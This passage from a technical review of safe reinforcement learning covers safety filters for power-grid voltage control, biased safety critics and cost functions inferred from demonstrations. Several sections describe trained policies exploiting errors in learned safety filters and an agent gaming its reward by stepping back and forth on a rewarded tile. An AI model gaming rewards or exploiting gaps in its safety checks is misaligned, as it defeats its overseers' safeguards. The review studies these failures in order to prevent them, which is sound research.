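where $\underline V$ and $\overline V$ are the voltage limits and the $\Delta v$ terms are the error bounds. Line currents and the power flow at the substation get similar margins.

On the 33-bus grid, agents trained behind this filter caused an average of 5.3 constraint violations over all of training, compared with 1,086.3 for the same type of agent without the filter and 1,029 for a constrained agent without it. Nguyen and Choi report a similar difference on the 123-bus grid. Their plots show no voltage violations with the filter on the 33-bus grid, so the few remaining violations probably involved line currents or the substation.

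After training, all three agents had zero violations on ten days of test data from each grid. Energy losses on the 33-bus grid were nearly equal, at about 26 kW. The filter's measured benefit was therefore safer training. The test was too easy to show any difference in safety between the trained policies.

The margin depends on the actions used to measure the error, because the error grows with the size of the action. A margin measured on small actions is therefore too small for large ones. In the one-bus example, suppose the recorded errors suggest a margin of 0.004 p.u. At a voltage of 1.04 p.u., the layer would allow 0.3 MVAr, and the true voltage would be a safe 1.049 p.u. At 1.02 p.u., it would allow 1.3 MVAr, and the true voltage would be an unsafe 1.059 p.u.

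Random actions on a grid with many inverters may have the same weakness. If the inverters act independently, their effects partly cancel out, whereas a trained policy may push them all in the same direction.

### Pretraining on an approximate model

Another approach is to train the policy on an approximate grid model and then continue training it on the real grid, as Guibin Chen (2024) proposes for reactive power control in *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control*. The method uses learned critics to estimate future voltage violations and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, rather than adding a safety layer. It also applies a squared penalty for missing the cost limit.

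The agent trained on 200 days of data and was tested on another ten. The table compares it with an optimizer that has an accurate power flow model.

| Grid | Agent's voltage violation | Agent's power loss | Optimizer's power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 0.0003 p.u. | 0.0426 MW | 0.0439 MW |
| 69 buses | 0.0004 p.u. | 0.0501 MW | 0.0343 MW |

The optimizer had no violations. On the 33-bus grid, the agent's losses were about 3% lower than the optimizer's, possibly because the agent went slightly beyond the voltage limits. The violations are averages in per-unit voltage, so they do not show how often the agent broke a limit.

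Chen does not say how inaccurate the approximate model was and reports no test in which the training grid differed from the test grid. The results show that the algorithm can control a simulated grid, but not whether pretraining on an inaccurate model is safe.

### How often grid studies learn the constraint

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 studies of voltage control. Nine of them correct actions with a projection, a safety layer, a shield or a similar module. The list does not record whether the correction relies on a learned model or a known power network, and the name of the technique is not enough to tell. SAVER, for example, has a safety layer but takes its constraint from physics.

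Other parts of the review suggest that known models are more common. Su and colleagues note that many projection methods for power systems rely on physical rules. Their formulation of voltage control uses the same matrices as SAVER. They classify 11 of the 17 studies as enforcing hard limits at every step, but warn that a linear approximation may fail to enforce those limits strictly.

Some newer methods learn the constraint. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) trains a model to predict the voltage at every bus without using the network's layout or line parameters. A projection then corrects the agents' actions. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) trains a classifier to accept or reject the combined action of all the agents, because each bus voltage depends on all their actions. If the classifier rejects the action, a separate recourse policy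 takes over.

### Many proposals, one executed action

When an agent trains behind a safety layer, its policy adapts to the corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to train such an agent. The first treats the layer as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, the layer changes it, and the agent learns how much reward the proposal leads to. The second treats the layer as the last step of the policy, so training calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action.

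Both must handle action aliasing, where the layer turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. In the one-bus example, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 5 MVAr all become 0.5 MVAr. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the smallest.

If the layer is part of the environment, the agent's estimate of future reward should become flat across these proposals. If it is part of the policy, the loss of information is exact. For one binding linear constraint, the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal through the matrix

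$$I-\frac{gg^\top}{g^\top g},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes any change in the direction of $g$. With a single inverter nothing is left, so the policy receives no learning signal from that step.

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the layer corrected proposals of 0.6, 1 and 5 MVAr to 0.5 MVAr, their penalties would be in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5 to 4.5. Nguyen and Choi use such a penalty, as does *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the layer was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment, but with suitable remedies the policy version could match or outperform the environment version.

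They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable reward is the same in both versions. Their analysis assumes that the layer's set of safe actions is correct. If that set includes unsafe actions that earn more reward, the agent has the same incentive to use them in both versions.

### Moving along the learned boundary

A policy can exploit a safety layer's errors without information about how the layer works. Suppose two inverters affect the voltage at a bus, which is 1.04 p.u. with a limit of 1.05. The layer has learned sensitivities of 0.02 p.u. per MVAr for the first inverter and 0.01 for the second, but the second inverter's true sensitivity is also 0.02.

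| Increase at first inverter | Increase at second inverter | Predicted voltage | True voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MVAr | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 MVAr | 0.5 MVAr | 1.05 | 1.055 |
| 0 | 1 MVAr | 1.05 | 1.06 |

The layer accepts all three actions unchanged. If using the second inverter reduces losses more, the policy will learn to choose the last action, which has the highest true voltage. Aliasing does not prevent this, because the projection removes changes across the learned boundary but not changes along it. A penalty on corrections does not prevent it either, because the layer corrects none of these actions.

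*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter converges to the best safe policy if the filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. With a fixed but imperfect filter, the same training would instead converge to the best policy the filter allows, including any unsafe actions that the filter wrongly accepts and that increase reward.

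Recent work outside power grids uses learned filters in this way. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy behind a learned filter, using a task reward with no safety term. According to the paper, its safety result is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, because the learned filter is approximate. FAITH keeps training the filter on stored experience, including earlier unsafe actions, which could correct some of the filter's errors as the policy changes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies to avoid unnecessary interventions by the filter. Fewer interventions may mean that a policy has become safer, or that it takes false-safe actions, which the filter does not block.

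Nguyen and Choi's results are the best evidence on this question from voltage control. Training on their 33-bus grid produced an average of only 5.3 violations, so little exploitation could have occurred. But their filter used physical equations, the correct network layout and a margin, so a filter learned entirely from data might do worse.

The test proposed for learned simulators would also work here. Researchers would keep the learned filter fixed, record how often the actions it accepts violate the true limit as training proceeds, and compare this with the learned filter's error rate on the actions of a policy trained behind an exact filter. They should also report how the policy behaves without the filter. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) similarly notes that a policy may be unsafe even when the executed actions are safe,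 because those actions include corrections.

### Wrong and outdated grid models

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) tests a controller with an inaccurate grid model, made by multiplying each line's resistance, reactance and capacitance by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5%. The controller uses this altered model, while the original grid serves as the real one. A classifier first predicts whether there will be a violation, and the agent acts only if it predicts one, so any violation the classifier misses would go uncorrected.

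Errors of this size should have a small effect on a linear safety layer. In the one-bus example, if the learned sensitivity were 5% too low, the voltage would exceed the limit by only about 0.0005 p.u. An outdated network layout could do much more harm. If operators had switched an inverter to another feeder, a layer using the old layout would still use that inverter to lower the voltage at its former neighbours, where it would now have almost no effect. Nguyen and Choi's margin does not cover this case, because they assume the layout is known and fixed.

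The benchmark by Pan and colleagues, which calculates its safety costs instead of learning them, also includes a voltage control task with batteries, solar panels and flexible loads. Under ordinary conditions, every method had almost no violations. The table shows how many time steps per episode had a violation, on average, under heavier load.

| Method | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|
| Agents without a Lagrange multiplier | 0.23 |
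| Fixed rule based on local voltage | 0.33 |
| Agents with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.83 |
| No control | 0.93 |

If violations were as rare in training as in the ordinary test, the multiplier had little to respond to, but this does not explain why agents with a multiplier did worse than agents without one. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the permitted band from 0.94–1.06 p.u. to 0.96–1.04, the fixed rule violated the narrower band in about 12% of steps. A test of a learned filter on a changed grid therefore needs a comparison with an exact filter on the same grid.

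## Safety critics that underestimate future violations

The safety layers in voltage control predict only one step ahead, but some violations take longer to develop. For example, a controller that empties a battery at noon may overload a line in the evening. A safety critic estimates the total cost of later steps, so it can discourage the action that leads to the violation. However, the critic is trained partly on its own predictions, and the policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost. Together, these can turn random errors into systematic underestimation.

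### The lowest of several estimates

The simplest critic is a table with an entry $Q_C(s,a)$ for each state and action. Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$. The Bellman update then moves the entry towards a target:

$$Q_C(s,a)\leftarrow Q_C(s,a)+\alpha\Big[c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')-Q_C(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The target assumes that the agent will next choose the action with the lowest prediction.

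Suppose the agent has five actions in $s'$, each with a true future cost of 26, just above a limit of 25. The critic's estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −2 and 2. Each estimate is correct on average, but the lowest of the five averages 24.67. With $M$ actions, the lowest estimate is too low by an average of $2(M-1)/(M+1)$.

| Actions | Average lowest estimate | Chance that it is below the limit |
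|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.00 | 25% |
| 2 | 25.33 | 44% |
| 5 | 24.67 | 76% |
| 10 | 24.36 | 94% |

None of the actions meets the limit, yet with ten actions the critic almost always predicts that at least one does.

The update passes this error back to $s$, and from there to earlier states. If new errors of the same size arise in every state and $\gamma=0.99$, the critic's cost estimate for the state ten steps earlier is too low by about 12.6, half the limit.

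Reward critics have the opposite bias, because the highest of several noisy reward estimates tends to be too high. A common remedy is to train two reward critics and use the lower estimate. Doing the same for costs would make the bias worse. With five actions, two critics give ten estimates, and taking the lowest would reduce the average from 24.67 to 24.36. A cost critic needs the higher estimate instead. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) points out that training favours both overestimated rewards and underestimated costs, so both errors can make an unsafe action look attractive.

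Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* why errors in cost estimates matter more than errors in reward estimates. A reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares a cost critic's estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25 and the critic predicts 24.5 for a true cost of 26, the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise.

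Most safe reinforcement learning algorithms use neural networks and adjust the policy in small steps towards actions with a lower predicted cost, which can have a similar effect to searching for the lowest estimate directly. Wu and colleagues note that this happens only while the multiplier is above zero, because otherwise the predicted cost does not affect the policy.

### Bias measured during training

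Researchers can measure the bias by running the current policy many times and comparing the average true cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this with 100 test episodes for an algorithm that combines a Lagrange multiplier with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that reuses stored experience. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded the limit.

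*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports the same bias in constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, two algorithms that collect new data with each policy. CPO limits how much the policy changes in each update, and PID Lagrangian adds terms to the multiplier update to damp its swings. In every environment shown, the critics throughout training underestimated the true costs, which were averages over 1,000 episodes.

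The paper's remedy, MICE, remembers unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It compares the current state with the 10 nearest states in its memory and calculates

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th remembered state. An exact match adds 1 to the sum, while a state at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. MICE also measures the critic's error on recent trajectories and reduces the extra cost if the critic starts to overestimate.

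In tests on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, MICE had fewer violations than PID Lagrangian and three other methods, with similar or higher rewards. Each method was trained six times for 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. On the running tasks, MICE's cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Its estimation bias was close to zero. The paper plots these results but gives no totals.

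The extra cost also makes the constraint stricter, which could reduce violations even if the critic is no more accurate. The researchers tested this by replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit seems to depend on adding the cost in the right places. CPO and PID Lagrangian do not take a minimum over actions when they fit their critics, so selection may not be the only cause of the bias.

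Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* that a critic can overestimate or underestimate cost, depending on the weight given to cost in training. They trained a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit and fixed this weight at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Selection can explain underestimation when the weight is positive, but overestimation must have another source. A correction that always raises the estimate could therefore increase the error when the weight is low.

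### Using several critics

Suppose an algorithm trains several critics with independent errors and uses the highest estimate for each action. If the policy chooses the action for which this estimate is lowest, the average bias in the five-action example is as follows.

| Number of critics | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.33 |
| 2 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 10 | +1.21 |

The MICE paper tested two critics in this way and found that the underestimation shrank but did not disappear. It attributes the remaining bias to correlated errors in the two networks. In the example, some bias remains even when the errors are independent.

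Because the right correction changes during training, Zhang, Lin and colleagues adjust it continually. They run the current policy, measure the critics' average error, and use it to decide how many of the highest or lowest estimates to discard. They tested two versions on nine robot tasks. The version based on SAC kept its average cost within the limit on all nine, while the other, based on a different algorithm, slightly exceeded the limit on four.

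Zhang, Lin and colleagues also corrected an error in the multiplier update. The limit applies to the cost of a whole episode, but many algorithms compare it with the average prediction over all stored states, including states late in an episode. With this comparison, a walking robot became too cautious and a swimming robot greatly exceeded its limit. They instead use predictions only from the first state of each episode.

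Wu and colleagues add a margin based on how much the critics disagree:

$$\hat Q_C^{\text{UCB}}=\operatorname{mean}(\hat Q_C^{1},\dots,\hat Q_C^{E})+k\cdot\operatorname{std}(\hat Q_C^{1},\dots,\hat Q_C^{E}).$$

If three critics predict costs of 22, 24 and 26, the mean is 24 and the standard deviation is 1.63. Adding $k$ standard deviations to the mean gives an estimate of 24.8 for $k=0.5$, which satisfies a limit of 25, and 27.3 for $k=2$, which exceeds it. This added margin shrinks as the critics' predictions converge, even if the predictions are wrong.

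### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate the risk of failure. One way to do this is to add a term to the critic's training loss that raises predictions for actions the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions in the recorded data:

$$\kappa\,\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_D}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big),$$

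where $\pi_D$ describes how often each action occurs in the data and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the term. If the rest of the loss is half the squared difference from a target $y$, the critic learns

$$Q_C(s,a)=y(s,a)+\kappa\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose $\kappa=1$ and an action makes up 20% of the data. If the policy now chooses it 60% of the time, the critic's prediction for that action is 2 above the target. If the policy chooses it only 10% of the time, the prediction is 0.5 below the target. Predictions for individual actions can therefore be below the target, but their average over the policy's choices never is. The target may itself be too low, so $\kappa$ also has to be large enough to make up for that error.

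Conservative safety critics also limit how much the policy can change in each update. The critic learned from states that earlier policies visited, and a policy that changes only slightly will probably visit similar states. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method satisfies the safety constraint with high probability during training and is asymptotically no worse than standard reinforcement learning. The review also describes a trade-off between safety and how quickly the policy improves.

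*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* gives an explicit bound for an update with both an extra cost and a limit on policy change:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $I$ is the total extra cost, and $\varphi$ is the largest permitted KL divergence between the old and new policies. The term $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected long-run cost, in any state, from using the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one.

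With the values from the experiments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varphi=0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. With $d=25$ and no extra cost, the bound is therefore uninformative once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.05. The proof also assumes exact long-run costs for the old policy, so the bound covers the effect of changing the policy but not the critic's underestimation.

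### The cost of caution

A conservative critic can flag more safe actions as unsafe, and these errors tend to persist because the policy avoids those actions. If the critic raises its predictions almost everywhere, the predicted differences between safe and unsafe actions may also become too small or distorted to guide the policy.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies most of the conservatism where the critic is uncertain. It estimates uncertainty $u$ from how strongly a training example would change the critic. It weights the conservative term by $\log(1+u)$ and doubles that weight when the predicted cost is above average.

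One method selects the most uncertain examples and gives them new target costs based on similar examples where the critic is more confident. This can smooth out random errors, but the new targets are not measured costs. If a small hazard lies between two safe positions, a target based on those positions could hide it.

The table shows average reward and cost per episode. The unconstrained agent ignores the cost limit.

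| Task (cost limit) | Unconstrained: reward / cost | Ordinary critic: reward / cost | Conservative critic: reward / cost | Uncertainty-adjusted critic: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
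| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The conservative critic reduced reward most clearly on the two button tasks, where its reward was 12% and 14% below that of the unconstrained agent. But it was not reliably safer than an ordinary critic. Its average cost was higher on four of the six tasks, although by only 0.01 on CarGoal1. Bethell and colleagues nevertheless write that conservative critics reduced costs further.

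The uncertainty-adjusted critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five tasks and a higher reward on four, but it had a lower cost than the ordinary critic on only three. Its average cost exceeded the limit on four tasks. The reduction in violations of about 40% claimed in the summary roughly matches the button tasks, where the cost was 37% and 39% below that of the unconstrained agent. Many of the results varied widely, so the small differences may be due to chance.

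There is stronger evidence that the uncertainty-adjusted critic guides the policy better. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared the direction in which each critic's predicted cost rises with the direction in which the true cost rises. The squared error was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the uncertainty-adjusted one.

However, the printed formula for their conservative term lowers predictions for randomly chosen actions and raises them for recorded ones, the reverse of the penalty described above. Unless this is a misprint, the term could make unfamiliar actions look safer than they are.

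### Predicting the first or worst violation

A critic does not have to predict total cost. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, predict how soon the first violation will occur. Their constraint decay function is

$$F(s)=\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain violation in 10 steps gives a value of 0.90, one in 100 steps gives 0.37, and no violation ever gives 0. The target for each update is

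$$c+(1-c)\,\gamma F(s'),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise.

Because neural networks rarely predict exactly 0, Yang and colleagues accept values up to 0.1. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, they would accept a state from which a violation is certain in 230 steps.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses the worst future violation instead. If $h(s)$ is the amount by which a state exceeds the limit, with negative values for safe states, the undiscounted target is

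$$\max\{h(s),\,F(s')\}.$$

Suppose a bus has an upper voltage limit of 1.05 p.u. and its voltage will be 1.03, 1.06 and then 1.04 p.u. The value at the start is 0.01 p.u., the amount by which the worst voltage exceeds the limit. Unlike a limit on total cost, this target does not let the policy offset one severe violation with good behavior at other times.

Neither alternative removes the selection problem, because the policy is still trained to choose actions with low predictions. In the reachability target, random errors also cause some upward bias, because the maximum of a known value and a noisy one is too high on average. The two biases may partly cancel, but they need not be equal.

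### Refitted critics and frozen cost models

A safety critic usually keeps learning from the policy's own experience during training. In the five-action example, suppose the critic predicts a cost of 24.5 for one action and the policy chooses it. The measured costs add up to 26, so the critic raises its prediction. The policy may then choose another underestimated action, and the critic corrects that prediction too. After enough attempts, the critic learns that none of the five actions meets the limit.

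The critic can correct its estimates of unsafe actions only after the policy takes them. As the policy changes, it also reaches new states where the critic makes further errors. This may be why critics in the MICE experiments kept underestimating costs even though the algorithms refitted the critics throughout training. Stored experience can slow the correction further, because much of it comes from older policies. Li and colleagues warn that their own method cannot reliably control costs early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

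A frozen cost model would keep predicting 24.5 no matter how often the policy took that action. Evidence of bias in refitted critics therefore does not show how large the bias would be with a frozen model. A direct comparison would require training two policies from the same starting point, one with a critic that keeps learning and one with a frozen copy. None of the studies described here makes this comparison.

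### When violations are rare

Even a refitted critic learns little about violations that almost never happen. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, its critic has fewer violations to learn from and may become less accurate, which can make the policy less safe again.

They derive an upper bound on the average relative error when researchers estimate $F$ from $K$ trajectories. If the number of steps to the first violation has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the bound is

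$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=100$, $\mu=100$ and $\sigma=50$, the upper bound on the error is 74%. Doubling both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ raises it to about 760%. A higher upper bound does not prove that the actual error grows, so the experiments are more informative than the bound.

In those experiments, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all 14 environments, and the policy's cost still spiked late in training. Yang and colleagues then added a second policy, trained to cause violations while staying close to the main policy. When more than 95% of states appeared feasible, this second policy collected half of the new data. They reweighted the data to account for the difference between the two policies.

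In most environments, this gave about ten times as many violations to learn from without increasing the total amount of data. In the four environments where Yang and colleagues plotted the critic's errors, the errors clustered more tightly around zero. Averaged over all 14 environments, the method had the lowest cost of the nine methods compared, and its reward was close to the highest. It is meant for simulators, where deliberate violations do no real damage.

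Rare violations also make bias hard to measure. If one episode in 1,000 contains a violation, a test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of finding none, and a test of 1,000 episodes still has a 37% chance. A critic that always predicts zero cost would look accurate in any test that finds no violations.

### When the cost signal is learned

Refitting the critic also does not help if the costs it learns from are wrong. Suppose a frozen model supplies the cost at each step and detects only 80% of violations. A policy with a true total cost of 30 then appears to have a cost of 24. Refitting brings the critic's prediction closer to 24, and the multiplier falls because this is below the limit of 25. If missed violations bring more reward than detected ones, the policy will shift towards them, and the detection rate will fall below 80%.

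The corrections tested by the MICE researchers and by Zhang, Lin and colleagues would not detect this error. Both compare the critic's estimates with costs recorded while running the policy. If a learned model also supplies those costs, the comparison shows only whether the estimates are consistent with the model's costs.

The MICE experiments used exact costs from the simulator. For noisy costs, the MICE paper suggests remembering states with a high expected total cost instead of relying on a single measurement. This would reduce the effect of random errors, but if the cost model consistently misses a type of violation, the total will omit it too. Correcting that omission requires an independent measurement of the true constraint, such as a full grid calculation or, for costs that depend on human judgement, new labels from people.

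## Cost functions learned from human labels and demonstrations

When a constraint depends on human judgement, researchers cannot use an equation or simulator to determine whether an action violates it. They instead fit cost functions to human demonstrations or to people's judgements of examples.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) infers constraints from an expert's behaviour. Engineers supply a reward for the main task and recordings of an expert who pursues that reward while respecting limits it leaves out. In the paper's example, the shortest route to a goal crosses a bridge occupied by a lion. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the bridge. The expert takes a longer route, which suggests a problem with the short one.

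The method assumes that the expert chooses a permitted trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$, where $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and a higher $\beta$ means the expert picks the best trajectory more consistently. Forbidden trajectories have probability zero. The method looks for the constraints that make the recorded trajectories most likely.

For example, suppose that routes A, B and C earn rewards of 10, 8 and 3, that $\beta=1$, and that the expert takes route B in all ten recordings.

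| Forbidden routes | Probability of choosing B once | Probability of choosing B ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Less than one in a billion |
| A | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| A and C | 100% | 100% |

Assuming that A is forbidden explains the recordings far better than assuming that nothing is. Assuming that C is also forbidden makes almost no difference, because the expert would rarely take such an unrewarding route anyway. The recordings therefore cannot show whether C is forbidden or merely unattractive. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours as few constraints as possible, so their method would probably allow C, even if it is as dangerous as A.

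With continuous states and actions, nobody can test every possible constraint separately. The researchers instead train a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that returns a number near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. First, a policy learns to earn reward while keeping the average of $1-\zeta$ below a small limit, with a Lagrange multiplier enforcing that limit. Then the network changes in the direction

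$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big],$$

where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs along a trajectory. This raises $\zeta$ on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on the policy's. Where the two behave alike, the changes cancel.

The policy may exploit an error in the learned constraint by finding a rewarding trajectory that the network wrongly permits and the expert never takes. The next update then corrects the constraint by making that trajectory less acceptable.

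### Stopping an agent from gaming its reward

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learned constraint could stop an agent from gaming its reward. In their LapGridWorld, the agent is meant to travel clockwise around a rectangular track and earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a golden tile. An unconstrained agent stepped back and forth at one golden tile and earned more than the expert, who completed laps. With the learned constraint, the agent matched the expert's performance.

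The method forbade stepping back and forth because the expert never did it, even though it was not dangerous. The method does not distinguish unwanted behaviour from unsafe behaviour. That helped here, but it could also lead the method to forbid a harmless shortcut that the expert had overlooked.

The researchers also used two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which can move backwards more easily than forwards. The true constraint forbade positions more than 3 units behind the origin. The algorithm was not given this limit, but the researchers knew it and could count violations. Agents trained with the inferred constraint again performed as well as the expert, as did agents trained with a constraint from a modified imitation-learning method. Agents did much worse when the constraint came from a plain classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from an unconstrained agent's.

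The inferred and imitation-based constraints seemed equally good until Anwar and colleagues transferred them to other robots. They used the constraints learned with the Ant to train a point robot, which earned reward for moving in a circle, and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the inferred constraint produced expert-level performance. Agents trained with the imitation-based constraint or the plain classifier never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint. These two constraints had apparently ruled out many safe actions as well. A constraint can therefore work well for the policy trained alongside it and still misclassify most of what other policies might do.

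### What demonstrations can identify

Many different cost functions can explain the same expert's behavior. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) describe the whole set. They call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is the best one that satisfies the resulting constraint, and they keep only those that explain the expert with the fewest violations. For each action, they consider how much reward an agent would gain by taking it once and then following the expert's policy.

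| Does the expert take the action? | Reward compared with following the expert | Long-run cost in a feasible cost function |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Equal to the expert's |
| No | Higher | Higher than the expert's |
| No | Equal or lower | No higher than the expert's |

The last row follows from assuming as few violations as possible, which means that a dangerous action that earns little reward counts as safe. This false-safe error is harmless while the reward stays the same, because the agent has no reason to take the action. But if engineers reuse the constraint with a new reward, such as a parcel to collect on route C, the agent gains by taking a route that the constraint wrongly permits. The transfer experiments by Anwar and colleagues were easier in this respect, because the original Ant could also have earned more reward by entering the forbidden region.

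An action with exactly the same reward is a borderline case. In one illustration, Yue and colleagues treat an unused route of equal reward as forbidden, but their formal conditions, summarized in the table, do not forbid it.

Demonstrations also do not show how bad a violation is. If the constraint allows no violations, the cost of a forbidden action can be any positive multiple of the extra reward it offers. The expert's refusal to take the action shows that its cost is above zero, but not whether it is worse than another forbidden action.

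Yue and colleagues then bound the error from estimating the environment and the expert's policy with limited data. Under this bound, the estimated set contains some cost function close to the true one. An algorithm still has to choose one function from the set, and it may not choose the close one.

### Assigning blame within a trajectory

Experts who are both safe and good at the task may be hard to find. TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) needs only trajectories from any source, each with a single label of safe or unsafe. It is given neither the cost of each step nor the limit on the total cost. Safe reinforcement learning needs a cost at every step, so the method has to infer which steps made a trajectory unsafe.

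A neural network estimates the probability $p_t$ that the trajectory is still safe after step $t$. Each step's score is the ratio $p_t/p_{t-1}$, and multiplying the ratios gives the probability for the whole trajectory. If the estimates over five steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.30 and 0.29, the ratios are 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 0.31 and 0.97, so the fourth step accounts for nearly all of the drop in probability. An action that is harmless early on may exceed the limit later, so the network keeps a running summary of the trajectory, and the policy receives this summary too.

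The policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{p_t}{p_{t-1}}\Big]\ge\log 0.9 .$$

Without the discount factor $\gamma$, the constraint would keep the average predicted probability of safety at 90% or more, but discounting weakens it. With $\gamma=0.99$, a step that halves the probability at $t=200$ contributes only $0.134\times\log 0.5=-0.093$, which is still above the limit of $\log 0.9=-0.105$. A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint even if the predicted probability that its trajectories are safe is only 50%.

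Low and Kumar first trained the network to about 95% accuracy on existing trajectories. During reinforcement learning, they kept retraining it on a mix of old trajectories and newly labelled ones from the current policy. In the tests, a trajectory counted as unsafe if it contained more than 25 costly steps. The table shows average reward and true cost over eight training runs. The "simpler model" estimates a cost for each step and a total budget.

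| Task | True cost known: reward / cost | TraCeS: reward / cost | Simpler model: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 40.2 / 25.3 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 40.2 / 22.7 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 18.0 / 28.2 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 15.3 / 44.0 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 3,097 / 20.3 |
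| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 2,624 / 99.7 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 2,491 / 16.7 |

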